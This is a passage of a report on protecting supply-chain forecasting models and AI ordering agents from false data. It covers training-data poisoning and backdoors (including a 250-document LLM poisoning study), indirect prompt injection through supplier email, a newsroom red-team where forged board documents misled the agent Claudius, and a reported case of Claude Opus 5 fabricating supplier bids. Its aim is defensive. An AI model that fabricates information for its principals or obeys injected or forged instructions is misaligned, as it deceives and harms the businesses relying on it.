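The same approach has exposed much larger thefts. In 2021 and 2022, about $2 million worth of Fitbit devices disappeared on the way to Amazon's warehouses. Amazon's investigators matched the missing devices to bulk purchase orders and found that those orders had passed through one warehouse in Indiana, according to Legal Newsline. A supervisor there pleaded guilty to mail fraud and received 15 months in prison.

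Reconciliation fails if one person controls both sides of the comparison. A trusted operations manager who handled invoicing at a trucking company in Fresno, California, ran a $1.6 million fraud. It came to light after an independent audit found he had deleted ten years of payment records, according to FreightWaves' *Fresno trucking company manager sentenced in $1.6M fraud scheme*. Someone who can both receive pallets and correct the count has the same opportunity with stock records.

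These frauds became public because prosecutors brought charges over stolen goods or money. A company has little reason to publicize a falsified record that only misled its ordering software, just as it has little reason to publicize bookings that relied on false ship positions. A supermarket does not have to explain an empty freezer the way Cisco had to explain a $2.25 billion charge to its investors.

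The distributor can make such fraud harder by having the workers who move goods report what they moved and someone else approve any correction to the stock record. The software keeps the old figure, the new one, the time and the names of both people, and nobody in the warehouse can delete that history. Two employees can still collude, so staff from another site should do some of the counts without notice. A shop with only two employees cannot fully separate these jobs, but its owner can review all large corrections weekly and count those items in person.

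## Protecting forecasting models from poisoned training data

Forecasting software usually learns from its own copy of past sales data. If staff correct a false figure in the stock records or accounts but not in that copy, the model will still learn from the false figure.

Suppose a fault at the tills doubles the prawn chain's recorded sales for one week in December, from 100 cases a day to 200. Staff repair the tills and correct the accounts by New Year. The model forecasts that week by averaging the same week in the past three years, so next December it averages 200, 100 and 100 and forecasts 133 cases a day instead of 100. The chain buys about 233 cases too many. The same thing happens in the next two Decembers, until the bad week drops out of the average. By then the chain has bought 700 unnecessary cases, as many as the tills falsely recorded.

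Accurate sales records can also mislead a model, because they leave out sales a shop missed while its shelves were empty. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) describes a test on hourly sales from 898 stores. A forecast trained on the uncorrected sales systematically underestimated demand. Training on sales corrected for empty shelves greatly reduced the bias, although the corrected figures were estimates.

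### Training once and updating continually

How long a false record affects forecasts depends on how the company updates its model. A model trained only once keeps its errors until someone replaces it, but later false records cannot change it. If the company retrains on a moving window, such as the last three years, a false record eventually drops out of the training data. It stays in if the company retrains on the full history, though its influence shrinks as more data arrives.

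Some systems instead adjust the existing model as each batch of data arrives, without going back to the old data. In a simple version, each day's new forecast is 0.9 times the old forecast plus 0.1 times the latest sales. One false reading of 200 cases raises the forecast from 100 to 110. After seven days of correct data the excess is below 5 cases, and after 22 days it is below 1. If the till fault recurs every Saturday, each error arrives before the last has faded, and the forecast runs about 14 cases too high on average. Deleting the bad readings afterwards does not correct the forecast, because they have already been blended into it.

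Companies accept this risk because demand changes. Researchers use the term *concept drift* for changes in the pattern a model has to learn, and *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) notes that these changes are usually unpredictable. A model has to follow real changes to stay up to date, but if it follows every change, it will also follow false ones.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out when defences can protect models that fit each new batch of data while staying close to the previous version. If an attacker poisons only a limited number of batches, however badly, checks on successive updates can keep the model accurate. The model can also stay accurate under frequent poisoning if the poisoning adds only limited noise that averages out to zero. But if a steady share of batches contains a consistent false shift,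 in some cases no method of this type can guarantee the right answer, because the shift is statistically indistinguishable from a real one.

This worst-case result applies to methods that use only the incoming data. A company can also count the stock on its shelves, which gives it information that the theory leaves out.

### What laboratory experiments have found

In an early experiment, *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) modelled a supermarket that used 70 days of sales to decide how much of one product to stock for a weekend. Its forecast was Bayesian, meaning that it updated a set of probabilities as each day's sales arrived. The software recommended 136 units when given the true sales history and 116 when given an altered one. Naveiro describes the attacker's goal as a cut of at least 20%, but this cut was about 15%.

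The supermarket also had a monitor, which compared the model's predictions with those of an alternative model and raised an alarm if the alternative did much better. The altered data would have triggered the alarm in one setup but not in the other. The attacker knew the forecasting model, the monitor, the supermarket's costs and prices, and every sales figure it received. Naveiro suggests that such an attacker could be an insider. Few outsiders would know as much, so the result, which covers one product, is a worst case.

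More recent research focuses on *backdoors*. A model with a backdoor forecasts normally until a particular pattern, the *trigger*, appears in its recent inputs, and then produces a forecast the attacker chose. The attacker needs access first to the training history and later to the live feed.

In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted thirteen existing defences to forecasting and found that most barely helped. The table gives some of their results for one published attack on road-traffic data, averaged over three forecasting models. A good defence keeps the first error low and the second high, because the second measures how far the forecast is from the attacker's target.

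| Defence | Needs trusted clean data? | Error on ordinary inputs | Distance from the attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Filtering out suspicious samples (Spectral) | No | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Pruning the model, then retraining it on clean data | Yes | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| Best earlier method used during training (PDB) | Yes | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard, the researchers' own method | No | 18.0 | 39.3 |

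Three other methods, which look for triggers in live inputs, did about as well as random guessing against this attack. Filtering did little because the attack altered only some of the road sensors, and normal readings from the rest hid the changes. Even without a defence, the error on ordinary inputs was not an obvious sign of the attack.

*The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) reported better results with a defence that cleans the data before training. To teach a model a false response, an attacker has to put false outcomes into its history, so the software looks for unusual movements that recur more strongly than the normal pattern for that time of day. It then replaces the outcomes in a suspect series with estimates from the other series.

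The researchers tested the defence on traffic, weather and electricity data with six model designs. The attacker knew the clean history and could alter parts of 30% of the series. Under the same published attack, 79.5% of the undefended models' forecasts were closer to the attacker's target than to the truth when the trigger was present, compared with 15.1% when it was absent. The defence reduced the 79.5% to 13.8%, while TimeGuard reduced it to 31.1%. When the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked, the defence still found 351 of 352 altered series, but the backdoor in the one it missed survived.

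The main drawback is false alarms. On unaltered data, the software flagged 8 of 21 weather series, compared with 8 of 1,156 in the other four datasets. Acting on those weather alarms raised the forecast error by 4.4%. In one test on poisoned weather data, the defence removed the backdoor, but it also raised nine false alarms, and the ordinary error tripled from 10.1 to 30.3.

Retail demand forecasts could be harder still to protect. The defence rebuilds one series from the others, which works well on roads because neighbouring sensors count many of the same cars. In the traffic and electricity data, the other series typically explained 93% to 98% of the variation in any one series. But one shop's prawn sales may be zero for days and have little to do with sales elsewhere. None of the datasets in these two studies records retail sales or stock, so the error figures are not estimates of a grocer's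 losses.

Research on routing software that learns from examples has a similar gap. *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* (2024) tests such software on altered routing problems and counts an attack as successful if the resulting route gets worse. The altered problems are false live inputs, so the test does not show what would happen if someone had poisoned the examples the software learned from.

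### What 250 documents can do to a language model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that a small number of documents can implant a backdoor in a language model. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training data, but the extra clean text did not protect it.

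The number 250 from the language models does not apply to sales records. In an ordinary average, clean data dilutes false data. If 250 records are each 50 cases too high, they raise the average of 10,000 records by 1.25 cases, but the average of a million by only about a hundredth of a case. The language models learned a response to a phrase that did not appear in the clean text, so nothing there contradicted it. A forecasting backdoor also depends on a trigger, so it might resist dilution in the same way. The two forecasting studies do not settle this, because their main tests poisoned a fixed share of the data instead of a fixed number of records.

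The finding is more relevant when a language model makes the forecast. In *Flowr*, the supermarket design, a language model fine-tuned on past demand sends forecasts to an ordering agent. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, specialized dataset. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share during fine-tuning, but they tested whether a model would answer harmful requests, so the same number may not distort a prawn forecast. Their result still suggests that checking where training records came from is necessary even when the training set is huge.

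### No public case in a working logistics system

There is no publicly documented case of an attacker poisoning the training data of a working logistics model. The evidence for such attacks comes from laboratories, where researchers control the data and know which records are false.

Several real frauds could have poisoned the data used to train forecasting models. Grab's drivers recorded trips that never took place, and bots filled an airline's booking system with false reservations. Any model trained on those records may have learned from them, but neither company has reported that. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major American provider of electricity-demand forecasts, but doesn't say that the attackers altered any training data.

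Companies may have had poisoned forecasts without recognizing them. But the distributor has much better evidence of ordinary recording errors, such as wrong stock counts, than of sabotage, so it should first choose defences that also catch those errors.

### Keeping false records out of training

Each record should carry its provenance, meaning which device or person created it, when, and who has changed it since. The company should also save a list of the records used to train each version of the model. If a till turns out to be faulty, staff can then find every sale it recorded and every model trained on those sales. In 2025, IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, published guidance from American security agencies and their partners that recommends tracking provenance and using digital signatures. A signature can show that someone altered a record after it was signed, but not that the record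 was false from the start, so a clerk's false entry can still have a valid signature and a complete history.

A company can use new sales records in the day's stock calculation immediately but wait 30 days before training the forecasting model on them. By then the company has card payments, supplier invoices and perhaps a shelf count to compare the records with. Staff correct or exclude the records that do not match.

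Delaying retraining may reduce accuracy only slightly while demand is stable. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten models on more than 43,000 series of retail sales from two datasets, with retraining intervals from a week to a year. Even models that went a year without retraining generally lost less than 5% in accuracy when predicting a single figure, such as next week's sales. Their estimates of the range around that figure worsened more in the daily Walmart data, and companies use such ranges to set safety stock. Zanotti attributes the good results to stable demand in both datasets. A delay therefore reduces accuracy most when demand is changing, and it helps protect against poisoned data only if someone checks the records before retraining.

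**Robust estimators.** Estimators such as the median, which reduced the effect of the scanning mistake, can also protect training data. Here are seven days of prawn sales, with one day's figure mistyped as 450 instead of 100.

| | Daily sales, in cases | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| True record | 96, 104, 99, 101, 98, 102, 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With one false value | 96, 104, 99, 101, 98, 102, 450 | 150 | 101 |

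The mean rises by half, and an order for the next week based on it would include 350 unnecessary cases. The median, the middle value when staff sort the figures by size, rises by one case. Even if three of the seven figures were false, the median would stay within the range of the true ones.

Forecasting models use many inputs, such as price, season and temperature, so they need a robust form of regression. Ordinary regression assumes that sales equal a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and finds the weights that best fit the records. *RobustLDS* (2026) defines the robust version as finding those weights when someone has corrupted some of the records.

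The method in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* pulls suspicious records towards the model's own prediction. Write *r* for the gap between a record and the prediction, and δ for a setting that controls how much error to tolerate. If the gap is larger than √δ, the method replaces the record with

adjusted record = prediction + δ / *r*

If the prediction is 100 and δ is 400, the method leaves a record of 110 unchanged because the gap is under 20. It changes a record of 140 to 110 and a record of 450 to about 101. It then refits the weights and repeats the process. On unaltered electricity data from New England, its average error was almost the same as that of ordinary regression.

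Robust methods can also discard real demand. If a shop sells 240 cases every Saturday and 100 a day the rest of the week, its mean daily sales are 120 cases but the median is 100, and a week's order based on the median would be 140 cases short. The software can avoid this by comparing Saturdays with other Saturdays.

### Checking a new model before release

A company can keep an approved model unchanged and give it the same inputs as each newly trained one. It then compares the orders the two models recommend, rather than only their forecasts, because a small change in a forecast can matter a lot for one product and very little for another. In Naveiro's experiment, a model frozen before the data was altered would probably still have recommended about 136 units. The gap of 20 units between the two recommendations would have given a buyer a reason to check the recent sales.

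Comparing the current model with a frozen one can reveal a change but not which model is right. Hu and Duan describe the same problem with successive updates, where a large change could mean that false data has corrupted a good model or that accurate data is correcting a corrupted one. The frozen model may contain old errors, so the company should keep several from different dates. The comparison can also miss a backdoor, because a model that contains one may agree with a clean model on every ordinary input.

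**Approval before release.** Someone who cannot edit the sales history should approve each new model. The approver needs a list of the largest changes in orders, the sources of the new records, and the model's accuracy on sales that staff have checked against payments and counts. Checking accuracy this way would reveal some poisoning. In the electricity data that Obioma and colleagues used, the average error on ordinary inputs rose from 369 after clean training to 611 after training on data from the main published attack.

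Approval can easily become a formality when there are too many changes to review. If the distributor sells 10,000 products and 2% of their forecasts change sharply each month for ordinary reasons, the approver has 200 cases a month, which take about 33 hours at ten minutes each. Ranking the changes by the value of the affected orders makes the work manageable, but false records for cheap products will then get less attention.

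All of these checks can keep a forecasting model from learning about a real change in demand. If a rival shop closes and prawn sales rise from 100 to 150 cases a day, a seven-day median stays near 100 for the first three days. The delay keeps the new sales out of training for a month. The frozen model's forecasts will differ from those of any model trained on the new sales, and a cautious approver may reject the newer model even though it is more accurate. Over 30 days, a forecast stuck at 100 would leave the chain 1,500 cases short.

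Physical evidence can often resolve this when more statistics on the same sales feed may not. If customers really bought 150 cases a day, the extra 50 have left the freezers and someone has paid for them. A shelf count and the card payments can confirm that within days. Meanwhile, a buyer can raise orders by hand for a fixed period while keeping the unconfirmed sales out of the training data. Physical checks work less well for demand that has not yet become a sale, such as a shop's advance order, because the distributor has to ask the customer, who may have a reason to exaggerate.

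### Going back to an earlier model

If a poisoned model is already in use, the company can switch back to the last version it trusts. Staff then use the provenance records to find all data from the same source as the poisoned data, correct or remove it, and train a new model on the cleaned dataset. They also need to recalculate any settings, such as safety stock, that the poisoned model produced. These steps are possible only if the company saved its earlier models and the exact data used to train each one.

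Cleaning poisoned training data fails mainly when it misses some of the false records. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, studied image-recognition models whose owners could identify only part of the poison. Removing that part and retraining from scratch undid 40.68% of the poisoning, because the new model learned the same backdoor from the remaining false records. Their method, which alters the trained model instead, undid 93.72%. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also warns that plain retraining is not the ideal standard when unidentified false records may remain.

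Editing a trained model to remove the influence of poisoned data is a form of *machine unlearning*. According to *Subtract the Corruption* (2025), false and clean examples become entangled inside a model, so the owner cannot simply delete the influence of the false ones. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on an image-recognition model and found that their success varied with the type and amount of poison, even when the owner knew which records were bad. For a forecasting model that takes hours to train, retraining on carefully checked data is easier to verify than unlearning.

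The company can reduce the risk of missing false records by removing everything a suspect source supplied during the suspect period, but this also removes accurate records. If a till was faulty for the six weeks before Christmas, deleting its sales from that period leaves the model with no data on that till's Christmas demand. Staff can estimate the missing sales from deliveries and stock counts, or use an earlier year's sales, but they should mark the replacements as estimates so that nobody mistakes them for recorded sales.

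## Limiting what autonomous agents can do on false data

An agent can make a bad purchase even when its forecasts come from a model trained on clean records. Ordinary ordering software applies a formula, so the same stock, sales and lead time always produce the same order. A language-model agent also reads free text, so a supplier's email can change what it buys. It may order different quantities when given the same facts twice.

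Agents also act quickly. C.H. Robinson's pricing agent sends a quote in 32 seconds, so one wrong fuel price could reach a hundred customers within an hour. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. The guidance, written by the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Large freight companies already go beyond that limit.

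### The beer game with agents as players

Most research on ordering agents uses the beer distribution game, the four-player exercise in which Croson and colleagues tested the value of extra stock. The game dates from the 1960s and grew out of Jay Forrester's work on how delays make industries unstable. The players cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

In 1989, John Sterman found that the players counted, on average, only about a third of the goods they had on order. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found the same bias in language-model agents.

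Long and colleagues gave all four roles to agents running the same model. Customers wanted four cases a week at first and eight from week five. The researchers ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model, with the same demand and instructions each time.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
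| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | About $1,240 | About $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Long and colleagues also compared the agents with student teams at Georgia Tech in a 20-week game, and report that the best setup cut costs by 80%, to $652 from the teams' average of $3,207. A few teams with very high costs raised that average. The median team spent $1,735, which is still more than the best setup. GPT-5 mini without any help averaged $2,142, which is 33% below the students' average but above their median. The model in the best setup is named as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but as Qwen2.5 3B in a table.

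The variation between identical games matters more to a company than the average, since it will live through only one of them. Write *q* for an order and *D* for customer demand. The variance of the order has two parts:

Var(*q*) = Var(E[*q* | *D*]) + E[Var(*q* | *D*)]

The first part comes from changes in what customers buy. The second comes from the agents and is the variation that remains when demand is the same every time. To isolate it, the researchers held demand at four cases a week. Orders still differed between games, slightly at the retailer and much more at the factory, and the differences grew from week to week.

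A simplified model shows how this happens. Suppose each agent's target stock varies by a standard deviation of σ for no reason. The variance of orders at the *k*th company, counting from the retailer, is then at least

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ<sup>*k*−1</sup>), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

θ is the number of periods of demand that each company aims to cover, and λ is the weight its forecast gives to the latest order. If θ is 3 and λ is 0.2, Γ is 2.6. When each target varies by one case, the retailer's orders have a variance of at least 2 and the factory's at least 56, so the factory's orders typically swing by about 7.5 cases even if customers never change what they buy. The model assumes that the agents' variations are unrelated and allows negative orders, so it is better for explaining the pattern than for predicting the size of the swings.

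A common remedy for an inconsistent model is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, and neither made the games more consistent. The agents' errors were partly systematic. For example, they overreacted to unfilled orders, and a majority vote does not remove a bias that all the copies share.

Two other remedies worked. One was to train the model further on simulated games, using costs from all four companies. Training a separate model for each company on only its own costs gave worse results than no further training. Real trading partners seldom share their costs, so few distributors could copy the successful version.

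The other remedy, a spending cap, needs no training. It limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand, and it cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. The researchers knew total demand in advance, but a distributor has to estimate it, and a false sales feed could corrupt both the estimate and the order.

### A typhoon warning that may not come true

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) reports the closest existing test of agents acting on an unreliable signal. In its version of the beer game, goods travel from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, then to a wholesaler and a retailer. Customers buy 0 to 8 units a day, with an average of 4. A typhoon approaches, and half the time it closes the port for three days, starting on day 17.

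On day 11, all four companies receive a warning of a 50% chance that the port will close. An update on day 15 raises this to 70% or lowers it to 30%, and the port announces its decision on day 16. Orders take four days to arrive, so the importer can use the warning to build stock only by ordering on days 11 and 12.

The researchers compared the agents with a formula that orders enough each day to restore a fixed inventory position. During a warning, the importer's target rises by

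extra stock = *k* × *p* × 3 days × 4 units a day

where *p* is the stated chance of closure and *k* sets the strength of the reaction. With *k* at 1 and a 50% warning, the importer adds 6 units, which is its expected shortage. Over 1,000 simulated demand patterns, the best reaction was half that size. It saved 6.3 cost units per run, or about 1%. With *k* at 1 the warning saved nothing, and when all four companies added the full buffer, costs rose by 62.8.

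Four models then ran the chain on ten of the demand patterns. The percentages below are cost increases relative to each chain's average cost when it received no warning.

| Who placed the orders | Extra units ordered after a 50% and then a 70% warning | Change in average cost from the warning | Demand patterns on which cost rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, *k* = 1, importer only | 14.0 | −2.0 (−0.3%) | – |
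| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 (2.6%) | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 (3.7%) | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 (7.2%) | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 (16.0%) | 10 of 10 |

The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but those for Opus and Sonnet are statistically significant. False alarms, in which the port stayed open, caused between 44% and 90% of the loss. Even when the port closed, none of the four chains gained from the warning on average.

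Companies that the port did not supply directly added to the problem by stocking up too. On day 11 the Sonnet retailer said that a possible closure was a reason to order slightly above average and build a small buffer. That sounds sensible for one shop, but the Sonnet wholesaler also ordered more, which drained the importer just before and during the closure. When the port closed, the importer's backlog, measured in units owed multiplied by days, was 191 with a 70% warning beforehand and 64 without a warning.

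Sonnet also gave the least weight to goods already on the way. During the closure, its importer ordered about two units a day more than its stock and incoming orders would explain, although nothing it ordered could arrive until the port reopened. The amount an agent ordered during the warning was therefore a poor guide to its losses. Opus, for example, ordered more than Sonnet but lost much less.

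Joo and colleagues cite a similar result from *ShortageSim* (2025), which simulates medicine shortages. Early alerts more than doubled stockpiling by language-model buyers, while total supply stayed largely the same.

The warnings in the typhoon study were accurate, in that the port closed 70% of the time after a 70% update. The study still gives a rough idea of what a forged warning might cost. When the update lowered the chance of closure to 30% and the port stayed open, the earlier warning had still raised costs by 28 units for Terra and 144 for Sonnet. A forged warning that later reports contradicted would look much the same to the agent, because the text alone does not show who wrote it.

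The experiment used one wording of the instructions, a low reasoning setting, and only ten demand patterns. Other settings might reduce the overreaction, but companies still have reason to test their own agents on false alarms as well as real disruptions. Routine ordering may not need an agent at all. In normal weather, the plain formula cost 593 units per run, less than all four models, including Terra at 618 and Sonnet at 1,051.

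### A fire at the supplier's plant

In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) tested three smaller models in a supply chain adapted from a classroom factory game. Customers wanted about 12 units per period for 12 periods. In half of the games, everyone learned in period 5 that a fire had destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods. The software blocked any order larger than a truckload of 60 units and any purchase the company could not afford.

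Amar measured how much more the orders varied than customer demand did. The table shows this ratio at the supplier, the last company in the chain, averaged over three games.

| Who placed the orders | No fire | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that passes on each order unchanged | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| A textbook ordering formula | 41 | 120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 130 | 179 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 52 | 110 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 85 |

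Much of the agents' variation came from ordering in bursts. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then bought large lots, although the game had no per-order fee to justify this.

Three games are too few to show how an agent reacts to a crisis, so a company learns very little from a single test in which its agent responds calmly. The table seems to show that the fire made Luna's orders far more erratic, but results varied widely when Amar compared two sets of Luna's fire games with identical customer demand and no technical failures. In one game the supplier's ratio was 8 the first time and 134 the second. At the factory, the fire appeared to multiply the variation by about six in one set and to have almost no effect in the other.

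The hard limits were more dependable than the agents. They blocked 9 of 864 orders, 8 of them because the company lacked the cash. The agents knew that the software enforced and recorded the rules, which may have kept the number of blocked orders low. Long and colleagues found that some older models complied much less, and two of them broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

Amar also found a false input that the test software had created. In the first round of games, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests and 8 of Luna's failed, for example because the model ran out of space before giving an answer. The software recorded each failure as an order for zero units. A distributor whose software had the same fault would see a failed request as a decision to buy nothing.

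### When someone lies to the agent

None of these three studies tested deliberately false data. The beer game agents behaved inconsistently even with accurate data, the typhoon forecasts were probabilities that nobody had manipulated, and the fire was real. The evidence on deliberately false data comes from other settings and is more limited.

*Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers, all of them agents. One dishonest operator controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. It received less than 5% of the revenue when it ran 3 of the 12 sellers, and 10% to 17% when it ran 9. The buyers therefore avoided most of the bad offers, but they also bid less often, so honest sellers lost business too. The buyers could see seller ratings that clearly separated honest sellers from dishonest ones, but they did not use them consistently.

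In a live test that went worse, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, with a second agent as its chief executive. The company wanted people to try to break the system. A reporter gave Claudius forged board documents that suspended the chief executive's authority and halted for-profit sales. Profits collapsed, according to the newspaper's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Putting one agent in charge of another did not prevent the losses. In its account of the wider project, Anthropic reports better business results than in an earlier phase but concludes that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remains wide.

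False data can also come from another company's agent. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model Claude Opus 5 set a profit record in a simulated vending business while fabricating supplier bids. A distributor's agent that negotiates with such a system could receive invented prices even if nobody at the other company intended to cheat.

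Supplier documents and messages can also contain hidden instructions, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to fix. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model processes both as one stream of text with no built-in boundary between them. Filters and training make such attacks harder, but he argues that nobody may ever be able to rule them out. He therefore recommends using controls outside the model to limit what the system can do.

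He quotes a rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A carrier can tell the distributor when a truck will arrive but has no right to release a load, so an agent that reads the carrier's email shouldn't be able to release one either. The distributor can arrange this by splitting the work. One agent reads messages and fills in a form with fields such as supplier, quantity and date. Separate software, which never sees the messages, uses the form to calculate the order.

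Using separate parts of the system to read email and spend money keeps an instruction in an email from reaching the part that spends. This does not help when a date on a form is false, because a false date looks exactly like a true one, so someone has to decide when to check the date.

### When a phone call is worth making

Suppose a feed reports that prawns are running out and the agent proposes a $200,000 order. There is a 2% chance that the feed is false, in which case the distributor will lose 60% of the order's value on goods it cannot sell in time.

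expected loss = order value × chance that the feed is false × share lost

For this order the expected loss is $200,000 × 0.02 × 0.60, or $2,400. A call to someone who can look in the freezer costs $50, so the distributor should check. For a $2,000 order the expected loss is $24, and the agent can go ahead without the call. The expected loss equals the cost of the call when the order is worth $50 / (0.02 × 0.60), or about $4,167.

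That threshold holds only if the call always reveals a false feed and delays nothing. If the call catches only 80% of false feeds, the threshold rises to $5,208. If the call catches every false feed but waiting for an answer adds $300 in late-delivery costs, the threshold rises to about $29,000.

The calculation should cover everything that depends on the same input. If one feed drives 100 orders of $2,000 each, with an expected loss of $24 per order, no single order seems worth a call. Together, the orders total $200,000, and one call could check them all.

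The bigger weakness is the fixed 2%. It may be a fair average for faulty scanners, which fail regardless of an order's value, but people who falsify data can choose which orders to target. Suppose the distributor places 1,000 orders a year and 20 of them are based on false data.

| Order value | Number of orders | False if errors fall at random | False if falsifiers choose the large orders |
|---|---|---|---|
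| $2,000 | 950 | 19 | 0 |
| $200,000 | 50 | 1 | 20 |
| Total loss if nobody checks | | $142,800 | $2,400,000 |

The overall rate is 2% in both cases. But when falsifiers target large orders, 40% of those orders are false, and the expected loss on each is $48,000 instead of $2,400. This can make an expensive check worthwhile. A distributor that applied the 2% rate to every order would refuse to pay $5,000 for an independent inspection of a large order, although the inspection would be worth almost ten times its price.

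Past checks give less assurance than they seem to. If staff check 50 large orders and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of such orders are false. Lowering that limit to 2% would take about 150 clean checks, and someone could still start falsifying data the next day. The distributor should therefore check every large order that it cannot reverse, whatever the estimated rate.

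It should also check some small orders, because if staff never check them, anyone planning to cheat has a reason to use them. Checking a random one in 20 of the 950 small orders would cost about $2,400 a year and also show whether the 2% estimate is still right.

### Setting the agent's limits

A cap lets the distributor limit its losses without knowing which input is false. If it normally orders 100 cases a day and lets the agent raise that to 120, a feed that falsely doubles demand leads to 20 extra cases a day instead of 100. The distributor also needs a cap on the daily or weekly total, since many permitted orders can add up to far too many cases.

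The software that sends orders should enforce the caps, because the agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt. The distributor should also calculate the caps from figures that a false feed cannot change. If the cap is twice the forecast and false sales double the forecast, the cap doubles too. Counts of goods that physically left the warehouse over the past few months are a safer basis.

**Agents should have less authority when their data is doubtful.** The act-or-check formula can also be used to set how much an agent may spend on its own. In the table, the call still costs $50 and the loss is still 60%, and only the chance that the feed is false changes.

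| Chance that the feed is false | Largest order the agent places without a check |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | $16,667 |
| 2% | $4,167 |
| 10% | $833 |
| 40% | $208 |

A ship position might move from the second row to the third when the ship enters an area with known interference, or when its last report is a day old. The percentages are guesses, but even rough ones lower the limit when the data gets worse. The agent should not make these guesses itself, because whatever misled it about the stock could also mislead it about the quality of the data. ASD's ACSC similarly recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

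**Confirmation before an irreversible act.** Staff can turn a truck around, but they cannot recall a load that has left with a thief, so the loss is close to the load's full value instead of 60%. Even at a 2% chance, the call is then worthwhile for loads worth more than $2,500. The confirmation has to come from an independent source, as with ship positions. ASD's ACSC suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. Several agents may catch one agent's mistake, but their agreement is not independent confirmation if they all read the same forged email.

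The agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that has broad access to payments, email and contracts, and whose output other agents come to trust. An intruder who takes over one minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent made them. A person who confirms the order with the supplier might notice the tampering, but a second agent that trusts the first would not.

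When two sources disagree, the system needs a default that does little harm whichever one is right. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That suits the release of a load, because a few hours' delay does much less harm than a theft. But an agent that stops restocking prawns each day will empty the freezers, just as phantom stock would. The safer default for restocking is to keep ordering the usual 100 cases until someone has counted the stock. The software should also use this default when the agent fails to answer, rather than treat the missing answer as an order for zero.

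For every order, the software should log the values the agent used, where and when each originated, the text the agent read, the model version, and any cap that applied. If a temperature feed turns out to have been false since nine o'clock, staff can find every decision that used it and cancel those that have not taken effect. They cannot reconstruct this record later by asking the agent again, because it may answer the same question differently.

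The agent's own explanation is useful but not enough. The Sonnet retailer's reason for ordering more sounded prudent, but it did not show that the wholesaler was doing the same. ASD's ACSC warns that full records of an agent's reasoning are long and repetitive, and therefore hard to search. Saving the inputs and actions as separate fields avoids much of that problem. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

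### When the crisis is real

Long and colleagues acknowledge that a cap can be too tight for an agent to respond to a real change in demand. If a rival's warehouse burns down, the right order may be several times the usual one, and a cap that suits an ordinary week can block it. A company that waits for approval may find that others have bought the stock.

The cost of this cap depends mainly on how fast someone answers. Suppose real demand for prawns jumps from 100 to 150 cases a day and the agent's orders are capped at 120. Each missing case costs the distributor $20 in lost profit. A false surge would make the agent try to order 200 cases a day, and each surplus case costs $15. Without a cap, staff would notice a false surge after two days.

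| Time until a person reviews the capped order | Cost of the cap in a real surge | Saving from the cap in a false surge | Share of surges that must be false for the cap to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | $1,200 | $2,400 | 1 in 3 |
| Four hours | $100 | $2,950 | About 1 in 30 |

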